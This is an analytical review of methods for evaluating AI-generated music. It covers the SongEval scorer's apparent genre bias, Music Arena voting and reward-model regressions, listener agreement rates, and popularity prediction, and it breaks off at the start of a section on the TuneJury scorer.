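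*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, a study by Yizhou Zhang, Wangjin Zhou and colleagues at Kyoto University and Tencent, found that this scorer rates pop about a point higher than jazz on its five-point scale, even for real recordings. The researchers conclude that the scorer uses genre as a shortcut. Their results show that scores vary with genre, but the reason is less clear, and human listeners also chose pop in most of the study's comparisons.

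### Whole songs and sixteen musicians

Yao and colleagues had ChatGPT write lyrics and style prompts in English and Mandarin, covering nine genres, and gave them to five song generators: Suno, Udio, Mureka, YuE and DiffRhythm. They removed tracks in which an automatic check found no singing. The dataset has 2,399 songs, averaging three and a half minutes. A small part of it is real songs and failures kept on purpose, such as songs that stop early or go off pitch.

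Sixteen people with formal musical training rated the songs, with four raters per song, so each person rated about 600 songs. They listened to the whole song and then set five sliders between 1 and 5.

| Axis | What raters judged |
|---|---|
| Overall coherence | Smooth transitions and a consistent mood from intro to outro |
| Memorability | A catchy melody, rhythm or lyrical hook that is easy to remember after one listen |
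| Naturalness of vocal breathing and phrasing | Whether the singer's breaths and phrases suit the words and the rhythm |
| Clarity of song structure | How easy it is to recognise the verse, chorus, bridge and other sections |
| Overall musicality | Enjoyment of the song as a whole, including melody, harmony and instruments |

Yao and colleagues want the ratings to reflect a consensus among expert musicians instead of personal taste. But some of these questions suit certain genres better than others. A long jazz improvisation may have no verse or chorus, and few people could hum it after one hearing. The guidelines allow high marks for unusual structures if the sections are clear, but pop still has an advantage on these questions, regardless of what the raters think of jazz.

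### Telling generators apart

On a test set of 250 songs, the scorer's predictions of musicality correlated at 0.916 with the experts' ratings. The test was probably easy, though. Vocal range, the distance between the lowest and highest notes sung, correlated at 0.751 by itself, higher than any of the four Audiobox scores. Yao and colleagues point out that this measure mainly detects whether anyone is singing. If it predicts musicality so well, many of the differences between the test songs must have been obvious.

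Results on other songs are lower. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used the scorer as its baseline. The organisers were a different team from the one behind CMI-RewardBench. Most of the final mark came from a test set that added songs from six generators missing from the training data. The baseline's correlation with expert ratings, averaged over individual songs and whole generators, was about 0.63. The organisers also found that competing models often scored the best songs too low.

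In *SongBench*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had experts judge songs from Suno and from LeVo, an open generator. When a pair contained one song from each, the SongEval scorer gave the higher score to the experts' choice 82% of the time. It did so 55% of the time when both songs came from Suno and 43% when both came from LeVo. Each figure is based on about 100 pairs, so the last two are consistent with guessing. Wu and colleagues' own scorer reached 62% on the Suno pairs and 64% on the LeVo pairs, but it had the advantage of being trained on songs from the same two generators.

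A hidden axis is a feature that changes a score although nobody meant to measure it. The generator's identity could be one. A model that recognised the sound of Suno and gave every Suno song a high score would do well on mixed pairs and no better than chance on other pairs. Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the quality gap between the two generators is large and easy to detect. Both could be partly right, and under either explanation the 0.916 is a poor measure of how well the scorer compares two songs of similar quality.

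### Five axes that behave like one

*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* begins by correlating the five axes with one another. Every correlation is above 0.95, so any two axes share at least 90% of their variation. The researchers therefore average the five into one score, which they use for the rest of the study.

Yao and colleagues had warned that some axes might overlap, such as coherence and clarity of structure. Halo effects and faults that occur together could add to the overlap, as with the Audiobox ratings. The study does not specify whether it correlated the experts' ratings or the scorer's predictions. If it used the predictions, the scorer may have merged qualities that the experts distinguished.

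Narrower questions may not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues criticise SongEval's overlapping axes and replace them with seven of their own, such as melody, arrangement and mixing, but their average scores for eleven generators still rise and fall together on nearly all seven. The ICASSP organisers took a more promising approach by looking for songs with a single fault, such as a memorable but incoherent song. Only songs like these can show whether a model has learned to judge five separate qualities or just one.

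### Genre in the training data

The study next counts the songs in each genre and averages their ratings. Its counts differ greatly from those in the original SongEval paper, although both sets add up to 2,399 songs.

| Genre | Songs, SongEval paper | Songs, genre study | Average rating, genre study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 459 | 1,131 | 3.50 |
| Country | 155 | 106 | 3.43 |
| World | 228 | 16 | 3.23 |
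| Rock | 324 | 253 | 3.17 |
| Electronic | 249 | 106 | 3.03 |
| Hip-hop | 145 | 287 | 2.90 |
| Blues | 195 | 70 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 105 | 262 | 2.73 |
| Others | 406 | 101 | 2.65 |
| Jazz | 133 | 67 | 2.44 |

The original counts probably follow the genre each prompt asked for, while the new ones probably describe how the songs sound. If so, the generators often produced pop when asked for something else. A song's genre label may then also depend on how well the song turned out. A failed song in which the singer talks instead of singing could count as hip-hop, which would lower the hip-hop average. Averages by requested genre would avoid this problem, but the study doesn't give them.

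Jazz could have a low average because the raters dislike jazz, because the generators produce it badly, or because the five questions suit pop better. Only the first would be a prejudice of the raters. One test would be to have the same musicians rate good jazz recordings by people. If those also scored around 2.4, poor generation would not explain the low average.

Genre only weakly predicts a song's rating. Judging from the error figures that Yao and colleagues report, genre averages account for roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings between songs. A model that gave every song the average for its genre would reach a correlation of about 0.3 with the ratings, so the scorer, which reaches 0.916, must have learned a good deal more than genre.

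### A shortcut as extra information about the label

The study's definition of a shortcut starts by dividing a recording's features into three groups: those that matter for quality (q), those that identify the genre (g) and everything else. Ideally the rating y depends only on q, so two equally good recordings have the same expected rating whatever their genre. The study measures departures from this ideal with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

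I(y; g | q).

This is how much information genre adds about the rating once the quality is known. It is zero if genre adds none and positive otherwise.

If pop songs get an average rating of 3.5 and equally good jazz songs get 3.0, the quantity is positive, and a model trained on these ratings learns to rate jazz half a point lower than equally good pop. But if jazz gets lower ratings only because the generators play it worse, q already accounts for the difference and the quantity is zero.

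Nobody can calculate this quantity for SongEval, because the dataset's only measure of quality is the ratings, which may be biased. The study instead measures how genre and score are related without holding quality constant, so its results are indirect evidence for the shortcut it defines.

A model can also learn to rely on genre even when the quantity is zero. The formula assumes that q is known exactly, but a scorer has to estimate it from audio. When the audio leaves q uncertain, the prediction with the smallest expected error lies closer to the average for similar songs, which for jazz is 2.44. This works on generated songs, where jazz usually got low ratings, but it scores a fine recording by a human jazz band too low, even though no rater was unfair to jazz.

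### Real recordings, ten genres

To test whether the pattern holds for real music, the researchers assembled two collections, each with equal numbers of recordings from ten genres. One has 500 recordings from MTG-Jamendo, a dataset for automatic music tagging. The other has 1,000 from *M6* (2024), a database for training detectors of machine-made music.

On the Jamendo recordings, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, with similar gaps on M6. These averages are close to those in the training data. A scorer that relied heavily on genre would produce this result, but one that judged quality would do so only if the real jazz were about as weak as the generated jazz.

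But nobody rated these recordings, so there is no direct evidence that the scores are wrong. The researchers assume that quality is roughly equal across genres, which equal numbers of recordings don't guarantee. The jazz in a free online collection could be worse than the pop.

Singing may affect the scores more than genre does. Yao and colleagues removed songs without singing from their data, and one of the five axes is about the singer's breathing. In *DiffRhythm+*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, write that SongEval "cannot score instrumental-only music" and use Audiobox for it instead. M6 includes background music as well as songs with lyrics, and many jazz and classical recordings have no vocals. The genre study does not separate recordings with singing from those without, so part of the gap between pop and jazz could be a penalty for having no singer.

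The scorer seems able to rank instrumental music. CMI-RewardBench found that it matched voters' choices on Music Arena in 77% of instrumental pairs and 71% of pairs with vocals. But the two clips in a pair come from the same prompt, so usually both are instrumental or both have vocals. A fixed penalty for missing vocals would cancel out and leave these figures unchanged. Comparing only sung jazz with sung pop would show how much of the gap between the genres remains. Some probably would, because the jazz in the training data had singing and still got the lowest ratings.

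Other evidence suggests that the genre ranking depends on the training data. Ma and colleagues' own reward model, trained on different judgements, scores classical, jazz and pop relatively high and electronic and experimental music lower. If the music itself caused the low scores for jazz, both models should score jazz low.

### Choices between genres

The researchers then compared the scorer's rankings with human choices in CMI-Pref, a dataset from CMI-RewardBench whose annotators chose the clip that sounded more "finished, natural, and professional". They labeled the genres with Qwen3-Omni, a general model that accepts audio, whose labels had matched the existing ones more than 90% of the time on the Jamendo and M6 recordings. The table shows how often people chose the first genre in each pair and how often the scorer ranked it higher. The last column gives the scorer's figure after the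 retraining described later.

| Pair | People | Scorer | Retrained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop over rock | 65% | 77% | 81% |
| Pop over hip-hop | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| Pop over jazz | 46% | 62% | 46% |
| Pop over classical | 68% | 81% | 84% |
| Rock over hip-hop | 89% | 64% | 68% |
| Rock over jazz | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Rock over classical | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| Hip-hop over jazz | 50% | 58% | 58% |
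| Hip-hop over classical | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Jazz over classical | 60% | 44% | 44% |

People chose pop more than half the time against every genre except jazz. The scorer favours pop over rock, jazz and classical more often than people do, which the study treats as overestimation. But a scorer always ranks the same clip higher in a given pair, while listeners' choices vary. If 65% of listeners preferred the pop clip in every pop–rock pair, the most accurate scorer would rank pop higher in 100% of those pairs. The scorer's 77% preference for pop over rock, compared with 65% among listeners, therefore doesn't prove bias.

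Pairs in which the scorer and people favour different genres are more telling. The study emphasises one such pair, pop and jazz. In three others, people more often chose a rock, hip-hop or jazz clip over a classical one, but the scorer more often ranked the classical clip higher. The study concludes that the scorer underestimates both jazz and classical, but compared with these human choices, it underestimates classical only against pop. Rock is the only genre that does worse with the scorer than with people against all four opponents.

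Some rows may be based on very few pairs. The study doesn't give the number of pairs in each row, but the exact percentages limit the possibilities. For pop and jazz, they match 6 and 8 wins out of 13. If there were only 13 pairs, people and the scorer differ by two wins. The percentages for rock and jazz could come from as few as four pairs.

The pop–jazz row has another problem. If people chose pop in 46% of the pairs and the scorer ranked it higher in 62%, the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of the pairs. The scorer's accuracy could then be no higher than 85%, but the study reports 88%. Either the accuracy and the win rates come from different sets of pairs, or one of the figures is wrong.

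Pairs that mix genres are also unusual, because both clips come from the same prompt. If someone asked for jazz and got one jazz clip and one pop clip, the pop clip didn't match the request. Annotators were told to judge musicality separately from the prompt, but Ma and colleagues suspect that people can't fully do so. Some choices in favour of jazz may therefore have rewarded the clip for following the prompt, and the SongEval scorer never receives the prompt.

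### Labels made by a machine

The study repeats the comparison on CMI-Pref-Pseudo, a set of about 110,000 pairs in which Qwen3-Omni made the choices. The scorer matches 54.9% of Qwen3-Omni's choices, compared with 68.7% of the human choices. The researchers attribute the drop to noisier labels.

People chose pop over rock in 65% of pairs, but Qwen3-Omni chose it in only 25%. Qwen3-Omni also chose jazz over pop in 75% of pairs, while people were almost evenly split. Noise alone can't explain these differences, because random errors would move every percentage towards 50%. The figures come from different clips, so they needn't match exactly, but differences this large suggest that Qwen3-Omni has its own genre bias. On Ma and colleagues' test pairs, its musicality choices agreed with the human ones only 60% of the time.

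The human choices are better evidence about the scorer than the machine-made labels, even though they cover far fewer pairs. On the machine-made set, pop's win rate over jazz differs by 55 percentage points between the scorer and the labels. That gap and the larger number of pairs make the case against the scorer look stronger than it is, because more pairs only give a more precise estimate of how Qwen3-Omni chooses between songs.

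### How close a recording is to pop

The study used a small classifier trained to distinguish pop from other music, whose output is higher the more a recording resembles pop. The rank correlation between this output and the SongEval score is 0.88 on M6 and 0.81 on the Jamendo recordings.

Much of this may reflect the genre averages. If pop has the highest scores and jazz some of the lowest, anything that separates pop from jazz will correlate with the score. The correlation within a single genre would be more informative. If the jazz recordings that sound most like pop also scored highest among jazz recordings, genre averages could not explain that pattern.

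A pop classifier also learns whatever helps it recognise pop, which may include a lead singer, a clear chorus and polished production. SongEval's raters were asked to reward some of these. The study describes the classifier as a direction in the "learned feature space". If those features come from the scorer itself, the test is even weaker, because training has already arranged them to predict the score, and a classifier built on them can easily end up close to it. Classifiers for rock or country, trained in the same way, would show whether the result is specific to pop.

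### Hard examples and equal errors

The researchers retrained the scorer with two changes. One raises each song's squared error to the third power, which gives far more weight to songs the model predicts badly. A song that is off by one point counts four times as much as a song off by half a point under ordinary squared error, and 64 times as much after the change.

The other change adds a penalty when the model is more accurate for some genres than for others. Because whole songs use so much memory, each graphics card handles only one at a time, which is too few to compare genres. The program therefore keeps a running average of the error for each genre and another for all songs, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between each genre's average and the overall average.

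| Training | All human pairs | Same genre | Different genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| Extra weight on hard songs | 69.9% | 67.9% | 72.9% |
| Penalty on unequal errors | 70.5% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Both | 71.5% | 70.3% | 73.5% |

The improvement is modest but appears in every column. It is less certain that removing a genre bias caused it. Adding a bonus to every pop song can't affect a comparison between two pop songs, yet accuracy rose more for pairs from the same genre (3.4 points) than for mixed pairs (2.2 points). The original scorer was also more accurate on mixed pairs, the opposite of what a serious genre bias would suggest, though mixed pairs may be easier.

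*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) cites the study as showing that a predictor "follows genre rather than quality", which is a stronger claim than the same figures support. The scorer was right in 67% of pairs in which both clips belong to the same genre, where following genre alone would do no better than chance. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising better generators.

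The penalty depends on the model's prediction errors, not on how high or low its scores are. Suppose the experts gave a jazz song 2.4 because they dislike jazz. A model that predicts 2.4 has no error on that song, so neither change to the training would raise its prediction. If the raters were biased, the retrained scorer would reproduce their bias more accurately. The method is better suited to a model that predicts jazz ratings poorly because it had only 67 jazz songs to learn from, and even then training can reduce the penalty by making the predictions for pop worse.

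The win rates show the same mixed result. After retraining, the scorer's win rate matched the human rate exactly for pop against jazz and moved slightly closer to the human rate in two other pairs. It moved further away in three pairs, including pop against rock and pop against classical, where pop now wins even more often. The other four didn't change. The correlation with closeness to pop did fall, to 0.68 for the M6 recordings and 0.62 for the Jamendo ones. The scorer therefore relies less on whatever the pop classifier detects, but its win rates aren't consistently closer to the human ones.

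The researchers acknowledge that more balanced ratings would still be needed, and that loudness or instrumentation could also be shortcuts. Adding a few hundred well-played jazz and classical recordings, rated by the same musicians, would test their explanation more directly than a new training objective. If the scorer learned to rate jazz low because its training data contained only bad jazz, these examples should correct it.

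### Should quality depend on genre?

The study assumes that genre should make no difference to a rating once quality is known. This is reasonable if quality means how well a recording succeeds as an example of its genre, since an excellent jazz record and an excellent pop record would then deserve the same score. But if quality means how much an average listener enjoys the music, a popular genre should score higher, because genre is part of what people enjoy.

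The study uses both standards. It treats score differences between genres on real recordings as a problem, which makes sense under the first standard. It then checks the scorer against human choices, which follow the second. In that data, people chose pop over classical in two thirds of the pairs. If the clips were equally good examples of their kind, a scorer without any genre effect would rank pop higher only about half the time, so it would meet the first standard but its rankings would differ from the listeners' choices.

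Which standard to apply can depend on how the score is used. Someone picking the best of ten clips made from a detailed jazz prompt compares jazz with jazz, so a constant difference between genres hardly matters. The difference matters a great deal when one cutoff applies to a whole collection. Chen and colleagues reduced about 120,000 hours of music to 25,000 hours for the final training of their generator, using a weighted mix of SongEval and Audiobox scores for songs with vocals. If jazz scores a point lower than pop, a cutoff like this removes most of the jazz, and the generator has few examples to learn from.

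A separate cutoff for each genre would prevent that without retraining. Keeping the top-scoring fifth of each genre preserves the mix of genres and uses the score only to compare recordings within a genre. But if the jazz in the collection really is worse, this keeps more bad recordings than a single cutoff would.

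## Music Arena votes: musicality, instruction-following and popularity

Unlike the musicians who rated songs for SongEval, visitors to Music Arena write the prompts themselves, so they can also judge whether a clip is what they wanted. But they cast only one vote on each pair of clips, which doesn't show how much they cared about musicality and how much about whether the clips followed the prompt. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two with a regression and concluded that musicality matters far more. The evidence is weaker than their figures suggest, mainly because the regression's scores for both qualities are predictions from one model.

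### One vote for everything

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several partners launched Music Arena in July 2025. A visitor types a prompt, and a language model rejects prompts that are offensive or refer to copyrighted music. Otherwise the language model works out whether the visitor wants singing, and the site randomly picks two generators that can handle the request. It plays neither clip until both are ready, so that a fast generator gets no advantage, and it hides the clips' lengths. The visitor chooses clip A, clip B, a tie or "both bad", and only then learns which generators made them. Visitors can download the winning clip, which gives them a reason to pick a winner.

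The site doesn't tell voters what to judge. *Music Arena*, the paper that introduced it, includes the full record of one vote, on a prompt for a Celtic punk song about the site itself. The voter chose a three-minute track over a 30-second one. The vote itself records only which track won, but the voter also commented that the winner's quality was much higher, although its style "wasn't quite what I asked for", and that the loser was shorter but had likeable lyrics. According to the log, the voter played about 49 seconds of the winner and all of the loser, which is enough to notice the difference in length even if the site doesn't display it.

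According to the Music Arena paper, voters will probably be mostly American and enthusiastic about AI. Artificial Analysis runs a separate site that is also called Music Arena. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* says that this second site's prompts come from a curated pool and from reviewed user submissions. Many of its voters therefore presumably judge music they didn't request.

### Two questions about the same pair

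Ma and colleagues' CMI-RewardBench tests music reward models. CMI stands for compositional multimodal instruction, a request that can combine a text description with lyrics, a reference recording or both. The benchmark includes Music Arena votes, ratings from two older datasets and CMI-Pref, the collection of human choices that the genre study compared with SongEval's scorer.

For CMI-Pref, 31 annotators judged 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. They read the request before listening, then chose which clip better followed the request, for example in its instruments, mood, genre and tempo, whether or not it sounded good. They also chose which clip was better as music, regardless of the request. They rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5 and explained their choices in a few sentences.

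The same clip won on both questions in 82% of the pairs. This may be a halo effect, or better generators may both sound better and follow instructions better. In either case, most pairs can't show which quality matters more to someone who votes only once, because both qualities favour the same clip. Only the other 718 pairs could show this, and annotators were less confident about musicality on those, averaging 3.3 compared with 3.7 on the rest.

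CMI-Pref's annotators also listened differently from Music Arena's voters, judging by the results of CMI-RM, the reward model Ma and colleagues trained. It matches about 73% of Music Arena votes when it processes up to two minutes of each clip, but only about 62% when it processes just the first ten seconds. On CMI-Pref, the same cut lowers its accuracy on musicality by less than a percentage point. CMI-Pref's annotators listened to a clip for less than 14 seconds half the time, so the opening may have decided many of their choices. Music Arena's voters seem to have responded to more of the track, although the longer excerpts may also help the model by revealing which clip is longer.

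### Predicting votes from two scores

CMI-RM gives each clip one score for musicality and another for alignment with the request. It trained first on Qwen3-Omni's labels in CMI-Pref-Pseudo, then on human judgements. Nobody had rated the Music Arena clips on the two qualities separately, so Ma and colleagues used CMI-RM's scores instead. For each of the 1,340 votes, they calculated A's lead over B on each score, and then fitted a logistic regression:

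P(A wins) = σ(1.23 × musicality lead + 0.20 × alignment lead + 0.06).

A should win 78% of the time if it leads by one point on musicality and the alignment scores are equal, but only 56% of the time if it leads by one point on alignment and the musicality scores are equal. The scales of the two scores don't explain this difference. Musicality scores vary more from clip to clip than alignment scores do, so adjusting for scale would make the alignment weight look even smaller.

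| Predictor of Music Arena votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Musicality score alone | 73.4% |
| Alignment score alone | 69.7% |
| Sum of the two scores | 72.6% |
| Regression with both scores | 73.1% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that musicality has an "overwhelmingly dominant influence" on preference, which agrees with MusicRL's earlier finding that text match mattered little to users. The accuracy figures look much less one-sided than the weights, since the alignment score alone correctly predicts only about 50 fewer of the 1,340 votes.

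Both results are possible because clips that score high on one measure usually score high on the other (the rank correlation is 0.85). The alignment score's accuracy shows how well it predicts votes by itself, while its weight in the regression shows how much it adds once the musicality score is known, which is very little. Ma and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the weights. A rough calculation that accounts for the correlation puts it at 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction, so the true alignment weight could be zero or twice the estimate.

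### How measurement error changes the weights

A regression gives too little weight to a poorly measured quality, an effect called attenuation. Suppose voters care equally about musicality and alignment. A voter's preference for clip A is then M + T, where M and T are the clip's true leads in musicality and alignment. Let M and T each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between them because good generators tend to do well on both. The musicality score measures M perfectly, but the alignment score is T plus random error with a variance of 1, so half of its variance is error.

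Each score has a covariance of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 with the voter's preference. An ordinary linear regression finds the weights w₁ for musicality and w₂ for alignment by solving two equations:

w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1.6

0.6w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.6

The 2 in the second equation is the variance of the alignment score, which would be 1 without the error. The solution is w₁ = 1.37 and w₂ = 0.39, even though voters care equally about both. The table also gives the results for no error and for a larger error.

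| Error variance in the alignment score | Weight on musicality | Weight on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.18 |

The alignment weight falls because a high alignment score is now often due to measurement error. The musicality weight rises above its true value because musical clips also tend to be well aligned, so the musicality score supplies some of the information that the alignment score has lost. The two qualities look unequally important because alignment is measured less accurately than musicality. If both scores had an error variance of 1, both weights would fall to 0.62 and the qualities would still look equally important.

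CMI-RM probably measures alignment less well than musicality. On one of the older datasets, the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings is 0.66 for musicality and 0.43 for alignment. On CMI-Pref's test pairs, it matches 78% of the human choices on musicality and 74% on alignment. Ma and colleagues left out MusicEval's alignment ratings because of mismatched files and prompts, so the model was also trained on more human judgements of musicality. But on CMI-Pref's 125 text-only test prompts, which most resemble Music Arena's, the gap is only one to four points, depending on the version of the model.

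The example is too simple because it treats CMI-RM's errors as purely random. With an error variance of 1, the two scores would then have a correlation of only 0.42, but CMI-RM's scores have a correlation of 0.85. The alignment score must therefore contain a good deal of musicality or general quality, which is plausible because the same small network produces both scores from the same features. Human ratings of the two qualities are somewhat easier to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in the 913 clips that Kim and colleagues analysed. If the alignment score is largely a second musicality score, its low weight shows that a second musicality score adds little to the first, not how much voters cared about their prompts.

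The musicality score also partly reflects alignment. CMI-RM uses the prompt to compute both scores, and it learned musicality from annotators who may have rated a clip higher because it matched the prompt. The musicality weight could therefore include some of the effect of alignment on votes.

Music Arena also reduces differences in how well the two clips follow the prompt. It sends requests for singing only to generators that can produce vocals, so voters never have to choose between a song and an instrumental that ignores the request for singing. As with MusicRL's votes, even a regression that fit the votes perfectly would mostly describe how people choose between two reasonable attempts at the same request.

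Kim and colleagues face the same problem with their own model, TuneJury, whose scores follow ratings of musicality much more closely than ratings of alignment. They point out that single votes can't show whether listeners give musicality more weight or whether musicality is easier to detect from audio.

Human answers to separate questions would be better evidence. *MR-FlowDPO* describes a listening test in which five people compared each pair of instrumental clips and gave an overall preference, then separate preferences for audio quality, text relevance and musicality. A regression of the overall choices on the other three would not need a model's predictions, although a halo effect could still distort the answers, because listeners who like a clip overall might favor it on every question. A simpler test would use the 718 CMI-Pref pairs in which one clip won on musicality and the other on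 alignment. New listeners could read the prompts and choose the clip they prefer overall. If they chose the more musical clip 80% of the time, that would directly support the claim that musicality dominates.

Until someone runs such a test, the votes are compatible with musicality mattering much more than alignment or about as much. The six-to-one ratio of the regression weights therefore does not establish how listeners weigh the two.

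### How often people agree

TuneJury matches 72% of the Music Arena votes in CMI-RewardBench, and the best other scorers match 73% to 74%. Whether this is good depends on how predictable the votes are. Two small studies of human agreement give a rough idea of that.

The second round of judgements on CMI-Pref's 500 test pairs matched 75.2% of the original musicality labels and 75.0% of the alignment labels. Both 95% confidence intervals run from about 71% to 79%. Agreement was lower among the 492 other pairs that happened to have several votes, at 72% for musicality and 69% for alignment.

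Kim and colleagues ran a smaller check on Music Arena itself, in which two of the researchers judged the same 30 pairs without knowing the votes. One matched 19 votes (63%) and the other 21 (70%), but they agreed with each other on 26 pairs (87%). If each picked one clip in every pair, these counts mean that both matched the voter on 18 pairs, both chose the other clip on 8, and they split on 4.

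The 8 pairs suggest that the researchers shared something the voters didn't, perhaps taste, professional habits or attention to faults in generated audio. The voters had written the prompts and knew what they had in mind, though some may have voted carelessly. But 30 pairs are too few to be sure that the researchers agreed more with each other than with the voters. The confidence interval is 46% to 78% for the first researcher's 63%, and 70% to 95% for the researchers' agreement with each other.

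A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which listeners agree with each other, as the MusicRL results also showed. By the same reasoning, if two listeners agree 75% of the time, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. An accuracy of 72% is 22 points above chance, while the best possible accuracy is 25 to 35 points above chance. The model could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy or missing more than a third of what is predictable.

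If the two researchers' tastes were typical of Music Arena voters, their average of 67% would put the best possible accuracy between 67% and 79%. A model with 72% accuracy may therefore match more votes than either researcher did without being a better judge of music. It has learned from many people's choices, including votes from the same site, while each researcher relied on their own taste.

On CMI-Pref, CMI-RM matches 67% of the musicality choices that annotators made with low confidence and 82% of those they made with high confidence. Close pairs therefore account for some of the errors, but the model still fails to match nearly one in five confident choices. Comparing those choices with the second round of annotations would show whether other people also disagreed with them or the model missed something obvious.

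Accuracy also depends on when people voted. CMI-RM's 73% comes from votes up to December 2025. On 799 votes from February and March 2026, Kim and colleagues measured only 56%. They attribute the fall mainly to new generators on the site, which suggests that accuracy depends on the generators being compared as well as on the voters.

### How many listeners a judgement needs

Each Music Arena vote comes from one person, so the site's data can't show how 10 people would have split on the same pair. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much extra raters help, though for speech rather than music. They used 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers. About half of the 94 participants read the answers, and the others heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, which gave about nine ratings per answer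 in each format.

The researchers estimated that real differences between the answers accounted for a share of 0.31 of the variation in single ratings of heard answers, which is poor reliability by the usual standards. Averaging three or four ratings gave moderate reliability, and averaging nine gave good reliability, at 0.81. The researchers also sorted pairs of answers by how far apart a language model rated them. One person's rating picked the whole panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time in the group rated furthest apart, but only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, in the group rated closest together.

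The format also changed which answer won. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some mismatches must come from close pairs with unstable averages, since the two groups agreed more often when the ratings were further apart. Random error probably doesn't explain all of them, because the winner changed in 68% of cases where the answers made sense only in the context of the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

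These results don't establish how many raters are needed for music. The participants were judging mostly what the answers said, and the answers were chatbot text written for the page and read aloud in a neutral voice. Music listeners may agree more when a clip has an obvious fault, or less when the choice depends on taste. But the study shows that it is unsafe to assume one judgement represents a population, or that a preference stays the same when people encounter the same content in a different form.

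It also found that people rated the answer they encountered second about 2.6 points higher. Music Arena's voters can play the clips in any order. In a later sample of 1,259 votes, clip A won 53.5% of the time, slightly more than chance would explain if the site assigns positions at random. This effect is small, and if most voters played A first, it favors the first clip rather than the second.

### Streams, likes and votes

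Song platforms record another kind of preference by counting plays and likes. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) trained a model on about 211,000 songs made with Suno and Udio to predict both popularity and aesthetic scores. The model used averaged MERT embeddings of each song and had separate outputs for streams, likes and SongEval's five axes.

To measure popularity, the researchers first ranked the songs by streams and converted each rank to a percentile p. They then calculated a score from 0 to 100:

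popularity = 100 × (p/100)^3.106.

The exponent gives a song at the 80th percentile a score of 50 and a song in the middle of the ranking about 12, so only songs near the top get high scores. Likes were scored the same way. Songs without streams were left out, as were songs less than two weeks old when the collections came out.

Husain and Herremans ran SongEval's trained scorer on every song and used its five outputs as the labels for aesthetic qualities, which no musician rated for these songs.

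| What the model predicted | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|
| Streams | 0.35 |
| Likes | 0.41 |
| SongEval's five scores | 0.73 to 0.75 |

By these figures, the model accounts for about 12% of the variation in stream scores and 17% for likes, but more than half for the aesthetic scores. SongEval's scorer computes the aesthetic scores from the audio alone and always gives the same recording the same score, so a second network can learn to reproduce them without any information about listeners. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that aesthetic quality is easier to predict than popularity. Any shortcut in the original scorer, such as scoring pop higher, would also become part of what the second network learns to predict.

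The number of streams a song gets depends on much that isn't in the recording. People can play a song only if they come across it, which may depend on its title and cover, the creator's followers, the platform's recommendations and how long the song has been online. Likes also depend on having an audience, but people can decide whether to like a song after hearing it. This may be why the audio predicts likes slightly better than streams.

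Learning the aesthetic scores did not help the model predict popularity. A version trained only on streams and likes reached the same correlations of 0.35 and 0.41. One likely reason is that the aesthetic labels came from the same audio the model already had, so they added no information about what listeners did. The labels could still have helped the model learn more useful features, but it probably had enough examples to learn those from the stream and like counts for 211,000 songs.

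This result doesn't settle whether popular songs are aesthetically better. SongEval's scores could correlate moderately with streams and still add nothing to a model that already uses the audio. Comparing the scores directly with streams and likes would be more informative, and human ratings of a few hundred songs at different levels of popularity would be better still.

Husain and Herremans also used the 1,259 Music Arena votes to test whether the predictions carried over to that platform. The votes covered 11 generators, none of which had supplied training songs. They trained several simple classifiers to predict the winner from the two clips' predicted scores. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates clip A more likely to win in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

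| Scores available to the best classifier | All pairs | Instrumental | Vocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted streams and likes | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| The same plus aesthetic scores | 0.642 | 0.686 | 0.560 |

They conclude that popularity and aesthetic scores contain complementary information about preference. In support of this, adding the aesthetic scores improved all five classifiers overall, at least slightly. But the best classifier's whole gain came from instrumental music. It got slightly worse on vocal pairs, even though SongEval is a dataset of sung music. With only 479 vocal pairs, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

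The predictions are also weak in absolute terms. Choosing the clip with the higher predicted aesthetic scores gave 0.527 on the newer votes, barely better than guessing. On the earlier votes, SongEval's own scorer had matched 74%, and CMI-RM's musicality score had reached an AUC of 0.80. Part of the difference probably comes from the newer generators, which also reduced CMI-RM's accuracy. The rest may come from errors in copying SongEval's scores, since a model can reproduce most of their variation across a large collection and still misorder two similar clips made from the same prompt.

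## TuneJury: one score from four kinds of human judgement

Music Arena collected only about 2,000 usable votes, including ties, in its first seven months. To train TuneJury, released in June 2026, Kim and colleagues combined some of these votes with three other public datasets. The listeners in those datasets had answered different questions, but all their answers helped train the same small network, which gives each clip a single preference score.

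TuneJury predicts listeners' choices nearly as well as the best rival scorers, but what its score measures is less clear. Some training labels record which clip people liked and others record which clip fitted a description, and the network receives no information about which kind each label is.

### Four datasets, more than four questions

Earlier sections discussed two of the sources, Music Arena and SongEval. The third is MusicPrefs, the collection of crowd workers' choices from *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*. The fourth and largest is AIME, from the survey in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025). The TuneJury website lists the number of training pairs from each source.

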